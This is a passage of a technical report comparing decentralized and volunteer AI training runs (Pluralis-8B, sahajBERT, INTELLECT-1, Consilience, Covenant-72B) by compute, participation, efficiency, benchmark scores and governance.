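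Another test used mixed hardware, with four learners on one generation of TPU and four on another. The slowest were 18% behind the fastest, and the team then added another 10% of random variation. Waiting for all eight learners left the chips idle 16% of the time. With a quorum of one and no grace period, no chips sat idle, but average scores fell from 54.4 to 51.4 on text and from 37.6 to 25.7 on images. Quality dropped because the syncer often merged the work of only one learner. Adding the grace period restored quality without creating idle time.

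In the other test, the number of learners varied. The team kept four running throughout and added up to twelve more part of the time, as if using chips that were free at night. With twelve extra learners, training took 62% as long for the same total compute, compared with 80% for ordinary data parallelism under the same pattern. With smaller additions, ordinary data parallelism took longer than it did with none.

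This set-up most resembles a multi-campus run, although spare machines can join for a few hours, as in a volunteer swarm. Each learner is a group of datacenter chips, the syncer trusts everything it receives, and all the hardware has one owner. Some of the results carry over to pooled clusters, which also have a moderate number of large participants, but Google's experiments don't cover dishonest members or consumer-grade connections. The next table lists the three Google set-ups, all of which the developer controlled from end to end.

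| Experiments | Model sizes | Replicas | Hardware | Steps between merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douillard and colleagues | 60 to 400 million | Mostly 8, up to 64 | An island of devices per replica | Mostly 500 |
| Charles and colleagues | 35 million to 10 billion | Up to 8, or up to 4 for the two largest models | TPUs | Mostly 30 |
| The Decoupled DiLoCo team | 2 to 9 billion | Mostly 8, up to 16 | TPUs, roughly 1,000 chips in all | 24 |

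### Tests under swarm conditions

In a swarm, machines can differ greatly in speed, and many of them can miss a merge. Google's tests included these problems only in mild form or not at all. Avraham and colleagues tested both on 1-billion-parameter models in Agora, the system used for the Pluralis-8B public run.

Agora splits the model into pipeline stages, and several machines, normally with one GPU each, hold copies of the same stage. The copies take their own optimizer steps and drift apart between merges, as DiLoCo's replicas do, but they periodically average only a small random selection of their parameters. In Pluralis-8B, they averaged 5% of the parameters every 20 steps, which took one four-hundredth of the traffic needed to average all of them at every step.

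The merge runs in the background while the machines continue training, so a machine may have taken several more steps by the time the average comes back. To keep the progress from those steps, the machine subtracts the parameters it sent from the average and adds the difference to its current parameters.

Training tolerated hardware inequality of up to 10:1, far beyond the 18% gap in Google's test. Agora's design helps by giving faster machines more text to process and giving more weight in the average to machines that processed more. The slowest machine therefore need not slow down a group that mixes old gaming cards with professional ones, as long as every machine can hold its stage.

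In the participation tests, quality suffered only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the averaging. In a stage with 15 machines, two could miss a round, but losing three would reduce participation to 80%. Occasional failures are therefore not a problem. Diskin and colleagues found that at least one of several hundred volunteers usually has network trouble, which is well within the limit. A regional outage or a badly connected group could push participation below the threshold.

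Agora's limit is compatible with Decoupled DiLoCo's ability to merge with a quorum of one, though it looks strict by comparison. In Decoupled DiLoCo, a returning learner adopts the shared parameters, so it doesn't stay out of sync. In Agora, a machine that fails to receive the average keeps its own values and continues using them to train on others' text. Google's team also saw quality fall sharply when the syncer regularly merged only one learner at a time. Both systems needed most of their members to contribute most of the time.

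Avraham and colleagues found that training recovered fully from the damage caused by low participation once the failing machines were gone. Agora therefore makes each machine monitor itself and quit if it fails two of its last three averaging rounds. The machine can apply to rejoin later, and if its copy of the model is out of date, it first updates from the group's averages without contributing to them. This rule protects the average but reduces the swarm's capacity, which is less of a problem when other machines are waiting to join than when machines are scarce.

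The tests also showed that letting copies drift can slow learning. For each piece of text, a machine first computes its stage's output and later recomputes it to work out the gradient. If a machine with a different copy of the stage does the second step, its slightly different parameters produce a gradient that doesn't match the original output. To avoid this mismatch, Agora sends both steps to the same machine, so it has less freedom to route work around slow or missing machines.

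Unlike Google's results, these are direct evidence about volunteer swarms because they cover single-GPU machines, unequal speeds and missed merges. However, they come from the system's developer and from models small enough that a 24 GB gaming card could have held the whole training state. They therefore test how copies of a model learn together as they drift apart, but are weaker evidence about training a much larger model that needs dozens of stages, each with enough machines to stay above the 85% line.

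## Runs open to owners of individual GPUs

In the Agora tests, Pluralis chose which machines were slow and when they failed, but in a public run, outsiders decide what hardware to bring and when to leave. Detailed records exist for two such runs, one that trained a Bengali language model in 2021 and the Pluralis-8B run, which ended in June 2026.

### The 2021 Bengali model

Diskin and colleagues recruited 30 Bengali speakers and 10 other collaborators to train sahajBERT, a Bengali language model. Bengali has more than 230 million native speakers but had few language models, which gave many of the volunteers a reason to want the result. Participants gave the organisers a username to put on a whitelist, and could then contribute whatever hardware they liked for as long as they liked.

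The model had 17 million parameters, about one five-hundredth of Pluralis-8B's, and every machine that trained it held all of it. Machines computed gradients at their own pace until the group had processed 4,096 samples of text. They then averaged the gradients and made one update. The speed of this process depends on the slower of two rates:

updates per second = min(samples per second from all machines ÷ batch size, averaged gradient values per second reaching the slowest machine ÷ number of parameters)

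The software recalculated the best division of labour about twice a minute. If averaging gradients was slower than computing them, it could switch a well-connected machine from computing gradients to averaging those of other machines. In a test on 16 cloud GPUs with links of 50 to 200 Mbit/s, this made training about 47% faster.

A model this small suits home connections because one gradient, at 32 bits per number, is 68 megabytes and takes about nine seconds to send at 60 Mbit/s. The model's design, ALBERT, keeps the gradient small by sharing parameters across layers.

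The volunteers used 91 devices, usually with 15 to 35 active at once, depending on the time of day. The median device contributed about a day and a half of GPU time. Training took eight days and ran 1.8 times as fast as on a server with eight V100s. On two Bengali tests, sahajBERT scored close to XLM-R Large, a multilingual model with 560 million parameters trained on 500 datacenter GPUs. sahajBERT scored 95.5 against 96.5 at recognising names and 92.0 against 90.1 at classifying news.

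These results are weaker evidence about home computers than the word "volunteer" suggests. The launch message, which Diskin and colleagues reproduce, directed people to Colab and Kaggle, which offer free cloud GPUs, and promised an option for local machines later. Some participants used gaming cards, but many contributed their free allowance of cloud GPU time.

The organisers also added 16 rented T4s. Their cost analysis counts 16 T4s as roughly equal to eight V100s, so the rented T4s alone might have matched the baseline. By that estimate, volunteers supplied about 45% of the computing. The volunteers' share may have been higher because the cloud provider could interrupt the rented machines.

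Some of the volunteers later helped train a version four times as large. Fourteen people took part, using free cloud GPUs and TPUs, and finished in 22 days. The organisers estimated that eight V100s would have needed more than three months. The GPUs and TPUs used different 16-bit number formats, and training kept failing until the team switched the TPUs to 32 bits.

### How Pluralis-8B worked

Pluralis-8B followed Node0, a public run in which Pluralis trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters. Node0 reduced its gradient traffic with PowerSGD, which replaces a large matrix with the product of two thin ones. For a matrix with a rows and b columns, the machines send r × (a + b) numbers instead of a × b, where r is small.

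However, a gradient is only useful for the step that produced it, so the machines had to finish each exchange before taking the next step. Avraham and colleagues report that this waiting became the main bottleneck. Parameters change slowly, so an average from a few steps ago is still useful. Pluralis-8B therefore averaged parameters in the background, using the 5%-every-20-steps scheme that Pluralis tested on smaller models.

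The model's 32 layers are split into seven pipeline stages. The first and last stages hold six layers each, and the five middle stages hold four each. Programs called trainers, which need no GPU and hold no parameters, pass the text through the stages. A trainer sends a sequence of 4,096 tokens to one machine in the first stage, receives the activations, and forwards them to a machine in the second stage. After the last stage, it sends the gradients back along the same route. Each trainer handles one sequence at a time, so about 745 trainers had to run at once to keep the GPUs supplied.

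The uncompressed activations for one sequence are 4,096 × 5,120 numbers, or 671 megabits at 32 bits each. Sending them over a 200 Mbit/s link would take more than three seconds. Pluralis-8B compresses the activations about 100-fold with a version of the subspace method from Ramasinghe and colleagues.

The method works because each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total. Pluralis restricted every layer's output to the same subspace, with about 51 dimensions out of 5,120. The running total then lies in that subspace too, apart from some terms that sender and receiver both already know. The sender can describe it with 51 coordinates per token, and the receiver can rebuild it exactly. The restriction limits what the layers can compute. The model has 8.6 billion parameters, while an unrestricted model of the same shape would have about 12 billion.

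Pluralis ran a gatekeeper called the Authorizer, which could check a machine's memory and connection, whether its software was unmodified, and whether other machines could reach it. The Authorizer assigned each new machine to a middle stage that needed capacity and gave it a short-lived signed credential that other machines could verify themselves. Nobody had to approve applicants by hand, so the run was permissionless, but Pluralis could change the entry requirements during the run and remove a participant by refusing to renew its credential.

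New machines also usually ran for roughly seven hours before their work counted. They spent 400 steps catching up from the group's averages and another 100 processing real text to prepare their optimizer, at about 50 seconds per step. Someone who lent a gaming PC for a single evening would therefore have contributed nothing to the model.

### Efficiency and training loss

The run lasted from 14 May to 23 June 2026. It processed 500 billion tokens and used 3.08 × 10²² FLOP, by Pluralis' measurement. Throughput settled at about 170,000 tokens per second. The GPUs had a combined peak of about 39,700 TFLOP/s (trillion operations per second) at 16 bits. An H100 peaks at 989 TFLOP/s in that format, so the pool's peak speed was equivalent to that of about 40 H100s.

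Avraham and colleagues report that Pluralis-8B processed 4.2 tokens per TFLOP of peak capacity, about 63% of the efficiency of a similar-sized Llama model training on a cluster of H100s. Slow connections explain only part of the gap. GPUs in the middle stages were busy less than about half the time, partly because Pluralis kept spare machines there so that departures would not slow the run. The last stage, which Pluralis ran itself, limited the run's speed.

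Pluralis-8B finished its 60,000 steps with a training loss of 2.41. Its loss stayed slightly above that of a centralized reference run, which covered only the first 27,000 steps. The reference used identical, reliable machines but the same compressed design and sparse averaging. The small gap therefore suggests that unequal machines, failures and departures did little harm over those steps, but it does not show how much the compression itself reduced quality. Janson and colleagues' results on small models suggest that the reduction could be substantial, but only an uncompressed reference run at 8 billion parameters would show how large it was for this model.

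Pluralis also stopped well before the end of its learning-rate schedule, which gradually shrinks each update. The schedule covered 154,900 steps, enough for all 1.3 trillion tokens in the dataset. At step 60,000 the learning rate was still more than 60% of its peak. Training usually improves further as the rate falls, so the model could probably have improved on 2.41.

The clearest test of resilience came near step 40,000, when many outside machines left at once. The model's loss rose briefly, then recovered without intervention within a few thousand steps, or a few days at most.

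### How much of the run was Pluralis' own

Outsiders could join only the five middle stages. Pluralis ran 44 machines, with 8 in the first stage, 4 in each middle stage and 16 in the last, and outsiders contributed about 60 more. The table shows how the computing was divided between stages from step 20,000 to 30,000. The last column is an estimate that multiplies each stage's peak computing rate by the share used for useful arithmetic, based on figures Avraham and colleagues report.

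| | Layers | Pluralis machines | Outside machines | Peak, TFLOP/s | GPUs busy | Share of useful arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 6 | 8 | None | 4,030 | 87% | 16% |
| Middle stages combined | 20 | 20 | About 60 | 27,658 | 42–50% | 56% |
| Last stage | 6 | 16 | None | 8,061 | 81% | 29% |

If machines in the middle stages had shared the work equally, the outsiders would have done about three-quarters of that work, or 42% of the run's total. That estimate is probably too high, since trainers sent more work to machines that responded quickly and Pluralis' machines had datacenter connections. Outsiders also missed the first 5,000 steps, which Pluralis ran alone. Allowing for that, they contributed roughly 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, less than half of the run's compute.

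Pluralis also used its own machines for jobs it did not trust outsiders to do. In each round of averaging, every machine in a stage sent parameters to that stage's Pluralis machines, which calculated the averages and sent them back. If a machine left while calculating part of an average, every machine in its stage would miss that part, so contributors' machines only sent parameters and received averages. Their most common failure was not receiving the results from one of the four Pluralis machines.

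The run therefore depended much more on Pluralis than on its outside contributors. Without them, each middle stage would still have had four machines, and training could have continued slowly. Only Pluralis ran the first and last stages and did the averaging. Pluralis-8B was a volunteer swarm attached to a small operator-run cluster, and its results depend on both.

### Who joined

Pluralis required contributors to have a GPU with at least 24 GB of memory, 80 GB of system memory, a download speed of 200 Mbit/s and a network delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. It accepted consumer and workstation GPUs and one datacenter model, the L40S. It excluded larger datacenter GPUs to show that the system did not depend on them, so the absence of H100s is not evidence of who wanted to join.

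Of the 330 contributor nodes, 55% had one of two gaming cards, the RTX 4090 or RTX 5090, and the rest had workstation cards or the L40S. But the median machine had 504 GB of system memory, far more than gaming computers normally have. This suggests that at least half the nodes were in servers, perhaps rented from cloud providers or GPU marketplaces. Avraham and colleagues do not give the machines' locations, but Pluralis' description of its runs mentions cloud and marketplace GPUs alongside home ones, which is consistent with this inference.

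The group also became less like a collection of home computers. Between late May and late June, the RTX 4090's share of connected machines fell from about 32% to 9%, while the newer RTX 5090's rose from 17% to 31%. The share with the L40S, a datacenter card, rose from 29% to 35%, and the share with the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, rose from 17% to 23%. By late June, most connected machines had one of these two cards.

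Connection speed made no visible difference above the 200 Mbit/s minimum. Delay seemed to matter more, since machines with the longest delays processed about 40% fewer batches per minute than those with the shortest. However, half the machines in the lowest-delay group had L40S cards and none in the highest-delay group did, so the effect of delay is hard to separate from that of the hardware.

Pluralis recorded 669 joins and 607 departures, counting a machine again each time it returned. About 61 machines were connected at a time for some five weeks, so the average stay was about three days. The average machine spent about six days in the run in total, so the seven-hour preparation was tolerable for most of them.

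The 330 nodes probably had fewer than 330 owners. Pluralis admitted requests from only 208 internet addresses, so some participants seem to have brought several machines. The mass departure near step 40,000 may be another sign of shared ownership. Avraham and colleagues list an operator's withdrawal, an outage at a provider and a network fault as possible causes, and the first two would mean that many nodes shared an owner or a host. Departures in a swarm like this are not independent, so judging the risk by the number of nodes understates it.

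### Were contributors paid?

Avraham and colleagues describe a public dashboard where contributors could see their score and ranking, but they do not describe any payment. Contributors seem to have covered their own electricity or rental costs. For comparison, Diskin and colleagues estimated that a volunteer with a single GPU would spend $9 to $30 a month on electricity and internet. Renting a server would probably cost much more.

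Some contributors may have hoped for a later reward, because Pluralis argues that participants should eventually share a model's revenue. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2025) argue that collaborations on very large models are not economically feasible without revenue sharing, and that there would be no revenue to share if any participant could take the finished model and run it.

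Splitting the model into stages gives some protection against copying, since each machine holds only a part. But an attacker could leave and rejoin under new identities until they had collected every stage. To prevent this, Long and colleagues insert a random invertible matrix T and its inverse T⁻¹ at the boundary between two stages. One stage absorbs T into its parameters and the next absorbs T⁻¹, so the two cancel out and the model behaves as before. After the protocol has repeated this several times, a stage copied before the changes no longer works with a neighbouring stage copied after them.

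The team applied 10,000 such changes to two models, of about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, with almost no effect on their predictions. The method added 1.6% to training time. Long and colleagues also found that repairing models made of mismatched stages took at least 60% as many tokens as training from scratch. The protection is therefore partial, since an attacker with enough compute could still save some of the training compute.

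Avraham and colleagues write that no single party in their system ever has the full model. In the Pluralis-8B run, this was true of contributors but probably not of Pluralis, which had machines in all seven stages and saved regular checkpoints. Any future payment to those contributors would depend on Pluralis choosing to make it.

### What the demand figures show

Pluralis received 3,334,054 requests to join and refused 99.98% of them. These figures greatly overstate demand, because one machine could send thousands of requests while it waited. Avraham and colleagues count 612 distinct clients, identified by internet address, of which 208 got in at least once. Of the refused requests, 89% were rejected because the run was full, and most of the others were malformed.

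The 208 clients that got in waited a median of 5.8 hours and a maximum of 11 days, and 106 of them were later admitted again. Of the clients that never got in, half gave up within 8 minutes and a quarter tried only once. Some of these may have been serious contributors who saw that the run was full, and others may have been curious people who would not have stayed, but the data cannot distinguish between them.

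Pluralis filled its 60 places within two days and kept them full for five weeks, which is good evidence that a run of this size can find enough participants without any reported payment. It does not show that a run could attract thousands of machines. If each of the 612 clients had brought one machine like the average contributor's, together they would have supplied roughly 200 H100-equivalents at peak, about five times the whole Pluralis-8B pool. This estimate assumes that every client met the requirements and would have stayed, and it leaves out people who never applied because they knew the run was full.

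Because of the cap, the run also doesn't show how well the system would handle more participants. Each machine added to a stage holds another copy of that stage's layers, which can drift from the other copies, and makes averaging more likely to fail. Pluralis therefore did not add machines to the last stage, even though that stage was slowing the run. More outsiders in the middle stages would mostly have added spare capacity. To use hundreds more machines, Pluralis would probably have needed to divide the model into more stages, train a larger model, or find a way to keep more copies in agreement.

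Even 60 outside machines strained coordination. The machines find one another through a directory that they store among themselves. After the run opened to the public, directory operations on Pluralis' machines initially took 9 to 10 times as long, though they later stabilized. Averaging in the middle stages took up to eight times as long. Pluralis-8B tolerated these delays because averaging ran in the background, but it never had more than 63 outside machines connected, so its results don't show what would happen with 600.

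## Runs that pooled multi-GPU servers and rented clusters

Pluralis-8B's machines had to exchange data for every piece of text, whereas pooled servers can each hold a full replica of the model and use the internet mainly to merge their replicas. The table compares the three best-documented pretraining runs of this kind, with compute calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B |
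|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Prime Intellect | Nous Research | Covenant AI |
| Start | October 2024 | 2025 | September 2025 |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion, of 20 trillion planned | 1.1 trillion |
| Training compute | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 5 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Each participant | Eight H100s | Not published | At least eight B200s |
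| Participants at once | Up to 14 | Not published | Up to 20 |
| Admission | Approved participants | Approved participants | Open |

### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 over 42 days in October and November 2024, on servers in up to eight datacenters across five countries. Jaghouar and colleagues thank a few companies for supplying the servers, including Hugging Face and the research firm SemiAnalysis, but most of the names they list are online handles. The researchers do not explain how these individuals obtained H100 servers. Most of the individuals probably rented them, since few people could afford to buy one.

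After every 38 minutes of separate training, the servers merged their updates by passing data around a ring, so the slowest link limited the speed of the merge. The median merge took 103 seconds with servers only in the United States, 382 seconds when the ring included Europe, and 469 seconds when it also included Asia. The share of time spent computing fell from 96% in the first setup to 83% in the last.

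The links were also unreliable, and in the first few days fast ones sometimes became slow for no apparent reason. Prime Intellect's software kept measuring the links and rearranged the ring to make its slowest link as fast as possible, but some worldwide merges still took twice the median time.

The run began with four servers and grew to 14. Whenever a server joined, the others stopped for 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the model. These pauses were acceptable because new servers arrived only every few days. If Pluralis-8B had paused for that long at each of its 669 joins, the pauses would have taken up two to four weeks of a run that lasted less than six.

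INTELLECT-1 coped well with gradual changes in membership, but when four of its twelve servers dropped out at once, training risked becoming unstable and the team restarted from a checkpoint. In a pool that small, a few simultaneous failures can remove a third of the replicas.

INTELLECT-1 averaged 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s over its 42 days, which is what five or six servers would deliver running continuously at the reported efficiency. Fourteen servers would deliver about 4 × 10¹⁶, so the often-quoted 112 H100s (fourteen servers) were a maximum that the run did not sustain.

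Jaghouar and colleagues compared INTELLECT-1 with models of similar size trained in one place. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores about 25%, INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5. Meta's LLaMA models, also trained on a trillion tokens, scored 35.1 with 7 billion parameters and 46.9 with 13 billion. On HellaSwag, which tests common-sense sentence completion, INTELLECT-1 scored 72.3 and the smaller LLaMA scored 78.2. The models were trained on different mixtures of text, so these scores do not isolate the effect of distributed training.

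Epoch AI compared models by compute instead. On its index of general capabilities, INTELLECT-1 would rank close to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model trained with a similar amount of compute at around the same time. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that the performance loss was modest. One pair of models is weak evidence, but it suggests the run did not waste most of its compute.

### Consilience and the Psyche network

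Nous Research, a start-up that develops open models, built a training network called Psyche. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company tested Psyche in December 2024 by training a 15-billion-parameter model for 11,000 steps. Nous then started training Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model.

Psyche uses a method called DisTrO, which exchanges updates at every step, whereas DiLoCo's replicas train alone for many steps. It can do this because the messages are very small. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* explains how:

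1. Each replica keeps its own momentum, a running average of its past gradients.
2. It applies the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses to compress pictures. The transform rewrites a block of numbers as a sum of waves.
3. It sends only the strongest waves. For each one, it sends the position and whether the value is positive or negative, without the size.
4. The other replicas reverse the transform to recover an approximate update and apply it.

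Replicas start the next step while these messages are still in transit. Nous Research argues that communication therefore need not slow training, especially for large models, because message size grows more slowly than the amount of computation.

Nous Research presents Psyche as a network that anyone can join, but it began with approved machines. In *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana*, the company promised that the test network would eventually include both datacenter and consumer GPUs. It did not publish the number or type of machines that trained Consilience, so classing that run as a pooled-cluster run is partly an inference. The company sized the model so that a single eight-GPU server could train it, which would make a replica too large for a typical gaming computer.

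Approving participants also helped make up for the lack of a reliable way to catch cheats. Psyche could give the same work to two machines and compare the results, but honest machines produce slightly different results because of rounding and because their copies of the model differ a little. A strict check would reject honest participants, and a loose one would let an attacker gradually push the model in a chosen direction. Nous Research wrote that finding a practical solution was still an open problem.

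Nous Research planned to train Consilience on 20 trillion tokens, which would have taken 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about ten times as much as Covenant-72B. The checkpoint that Lidin and colleagues later evaluated had been trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, 6% of the plan. They still described the run as ongoing in March 2026, but Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* refers to Consilience in the past tense and says the company was "moving from provability to performance" with other models.

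The checkpoint performed poorly in tests by Lidin and colleagues. It scored 24.2 on MMLU, no better than guessing, while INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 with about a fifth of the compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Consilience scored 31.1 and INTELLECT-1 scored 44.8. These results may understate the method, because an unfinished run would normally improve as its learning rate falls, and Nous Research deliberately chose broad training data over data that raises test scores. Even so, Consilience is much better evidence that a run can keep going over the internet than that it produces a good model.

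Nous Research has better evidence from fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model. It trained Hermes 4.3, which is based on a 36-billion-parameter ByteDance model, once in a single cluster and once on 24 Psyche nodes in several datacenters. According to Nous Research, the Psyche version did better on a set of tests, and communication added no waiting time. The nodes processed 144,000 tokens per second, which implies about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

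The two versions also used different optimizers, so DisTrO might have raised the scores for reasons unrelated to distribution. Fine-tuning is an easier test than pretraining because the model already works before fine-tuning starts. The result therefore does not make up for Consilience's weak scores, but it does show that datacenter nodes can use Psyche to produce a model its developer was willing to release.

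### Covenant-72B's open admission

Covenant AI opened its run to anyone with the required hardware. It used Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in cryptocurrency for computing work. Bittensor has many subnets, each with its own task, and the training ran on Subnet 3, called Templar.

Open admission meant that the run needed a way to reject useless or dishonest work. Lidin and colleagues describe a mechanism called Gauntlet, which works in rounds:

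1. Each peer receives a share of the training text, trains on it for 30 steps, and uploads a compressed update to its own storage account at Cloudflare, an internet company.
2. A program called the validator runs quick checks on every peer, such as whether its copy of the model is in step with the others.
3. For a sample of peers, the validator measures the model's loss on small batches of text before and after applying the peer's update. Bigger improvements earn higher scores.
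4. The validator also compares the improvement on the peer's own text with the improvement on randomly chosen text. If the random text improves more, the peer receives a negative score, because it may have copied someone else's update.
5. The validator selects at most 20 updates, and every peer downloads and applies them.

Before averaging, the peers' software also rescales the updates using their median size, so that one abnormally large update cannot dominate.

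This mechanism removed the need for a whitelist, and participants did not have to trust one another, but the run was still partly centralized. All participants relied on the validator's choices and on Cloudflare's storage, and Covenant AI set the hardware requirement, the limit of 20 and the learning rate.

An average of 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round, and 16.9 of those updates reached the model. The surplus was deliberate, so that a waiting peer could quickly replace one that left, but it meant that almost a third of the submitted work had no direct effect on the model. For part of the run, participation was still lower than Covenant AI had planned, and the team extended the learning-rate schedule to reach its token target. Enough owners of this kind of server seem to have been available to keep the run going, but not many more.

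### Who the peers were

Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 blockchain identities that contributed during the run. They call this a lower bound on the number of participants, because an identity can pass from one owner to another. But an operator could also hold several identities, so there could be fewer owners than identities. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) restated the figure as more than 70 "independent miners", while Covenant AI's model card claims only "20+ independent contributors", and neither lists the owners.

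*Templar's Exit*, an unsigned critical blog post from Own Your Mind, estimates that the eight B200s required to take part in Covenant-72B cost $240,000 to $320,000. It concludes that the run brought together small research operations and excluded hobbyists. That is right if participants had to own the hardware, but someone without $240,000 could have rented a server for a few weeks.

Peers could rent their hardware. Covenant AI also ran Basilica, a Bittensor subnet, and a guide listed as MCP Market's *templar miner management* included instructions for getting hardware through Basilica's GPU rentals. If many peers did this, machines with different operators could have shared a supplier or even a datacenter. There is no public record of how many peers rented, from whom, or where their machines were, so the number of identities is weak evidence of how widely the hardware was spread.

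Peers earned tokens, which covered at least some of their costs. According to The TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?*, the subnet destroyed half of the tokens set aside for miners during the run. The value of the other half depended on a volatile market, and peers did not publish their costs. Covenant-72B shows that token payments can attract dozens of server operators for several months, but not whether they covered the full cost of the compute.

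### How good Covenant-72B was

Lidin and colleagues compared the model with two others of similar size trained in ordinary clusters. One was LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. The other was K2, a 65-billion-parameter model from the open research project LLM360 that is unrelated to the Kimi models of the same name. The scores are the percentages of questions answered correctly with no worked examples in the prompt.

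| | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of the seven tests and LLaMA-2-70B on two, and it was trained on fewer tokens than either. Lidin and colleagues reasonably call it "broadly competitive" with both models. Distributed training did not cause a severe loss of quality on these tests.

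Covenant-72B's lead over both models on MMLU depended on a choice of training data, though. Covenant AI finished pretraining with a short phase on higher-quality data, including instructions, mathematics and code. This phase used only 14.2 billion tokens, about 1.3% of the total, but it raised the MMLU score from 62.5 to 67.1, while four of the other six scores fell slightly. Without it, Covenant-72B would have scored below both models on MMLU.

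A fair comparison would use the same model trained in one cluster on the same text, which Lidin and colleagues did only at small scale. A distributed run that lost some quality could still match LLaMA-2-70B if it had better data. The model was also well behind centralized models of the same size when it came out. Own Your Mind reports MMLU scores of about 80 for LLaMA-3-70B and about 85 for Qwen2.5-72B, both of which had been public for over a year by then.

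### Whether the stated link speeds could carry the run

Lidin and colleagues report that merges took 70 seconds on average over links of at most 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads. These figures are inconsistent with the size of the updates.

The compression method, SparseLoCo, sends one of every 64 values. It uses 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. For 72.7 billion parameters, an update is therefore

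72.7 × 10⁹ ÷ 64 × 14 bits ≈ 15.9 gigabits, or about 2 gigabytes.

This matches the reported compression of more than 146-fold, since 64 values at 32 bits each take 2,048 bits, and 2,048 ÷ 14 is about 146.

Uploading 2 gigabytes at 110 Mbit/s takes 145 seconds, twice the reported time for the whole merge. Each peer must also download the other peers' updates, which takes about nine minutes at 500 Mbit/s for seventeen updates (34 gigabytes). The download would take longer with the full 20 peers.

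The numbers would nearly fit if the limits were in megabytes per second, which would make them eight times as high. The upload would then take 18 seconds and the downloads 68. Lidin and colleagues also report a merge time of 12 seconds for an earlier test with 8 billion parameters and 15 peers under the same stated limits. If that test used the same compression, the upload alone would take 16 seconds at 110 megabits per second, but 2 seconds at 110 megabytes per second.

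This inconsistency does not prove the paper contains an error. The peers may have started some transfers during the computing phase, although Lidin and colleagues describe communication as a separate phase. A mix-up of units is a simple explanation, but only the run's network records could confirm it.

The difference between megabytes and megabits matters for claims about "commodity internet". A speed of 500 megabytes per second is 4 Gbit/s, which matches INTELLECT-1's fastest links and is well beyond most household connections. If peers had 500 Mbit/s, each merge would have taken about 11 minutes and the GPUs would have been in their computing phase for only 64% of the time, instead of the reported 94.5%. Training would still have been possible, so the inconsistency mainly affects the estimate of efficiency.

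### Covenant-72B's throughput

The run averaged 6.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, calculated from its token count and the length of its rounds. By the usual formula, training on 1.1 trillion tokens took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The run had 6,190 rounds, each with 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, for a total of 91 days.

Estimating from the number of peers gives a slightly higher result. Each peer processed 11.8 million tokens per round (30 steps, each with 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens). With 16.9 peers, this gives 6.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. But it implies 1.23 trillion tokens over the run, about 12% more than Lidin and colleagues report, so the first estimate is probably safer. Both estimates are close to four times INTELLECT-1's average.

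These figures describe the run while it was going, and the calendar average was lower. The TAO Daily, a site that covers Bittensor, reported the launch on 16 September 2025, and Own Your Mind dates the run from 12 September to 10 March 2026. Over those 179 days, the average is 3.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The true average was probably a little higher, because the announcement also came on 10 March, after the team had fine-tuned the model and written its report. The question about link speeds can't be settled from the dates, because even with 11-minute merges the run would have taken only about 134 days.

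Nvidia rates the B200 at about 2,250 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, so a peer's eight GPUs peak at about 18,000 TFLOP/s. During the computing phase, a peer delivered about 4,300 TFLOP/s, or 24% of that peak, while INTELLECT-1's servers reached 43% of their peak when they were not communicating. The fixed 20-minute window may be one reason, since a fast server gains nothing by finishing early. The reported 94.5% utilization includes the whole window as busy time, so it does not reflect this loss. After the run, Templar started a contest in which miners competed to write training code that used more of a GPU's peak speed.

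Epoch AI puts Templar's "effective throughput" at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 13 to 15 times these estimates. This is implausible as a measure of useful training because each peer processed a fixed amount of text in a fixed time, which limited 20 peers to 8.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, however powerful their servers were. Epoch AI's figure is close to the combined 8-bit peak of 24 peers' GPUs, so it may describe the hardware instead of the training.

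Epoch AI compared Templar with a frontier datacenter capable of about 3 × 10²⁰ effective FLOP/s and found a gap of roughly 300-fold. The corrected figure of 6.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for Covenant-72B widens that gap to about 5,000-fold.

### Who controlled the network

In April 2026, after Covenant-72B was complete, Covenant AI left Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the three-person group that approves network upgrades. Dare also wrote that Steeves had suspended token payments to Covenant AI's subnets, removed its moderators' powers, withdrawn infrastructure and sold tokens to apply pressure. Steeves replied the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said that he had no power to suspend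 payments and had sold a small part of his holdings because the subnets were not running. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts, which he said were honest criticism, but did not respond to the claim that he controlled upgrades. These accounts don't establish who controlled the network, but the dispute shows that a network can be open to any peer while power over its rules and payments is concentrated.

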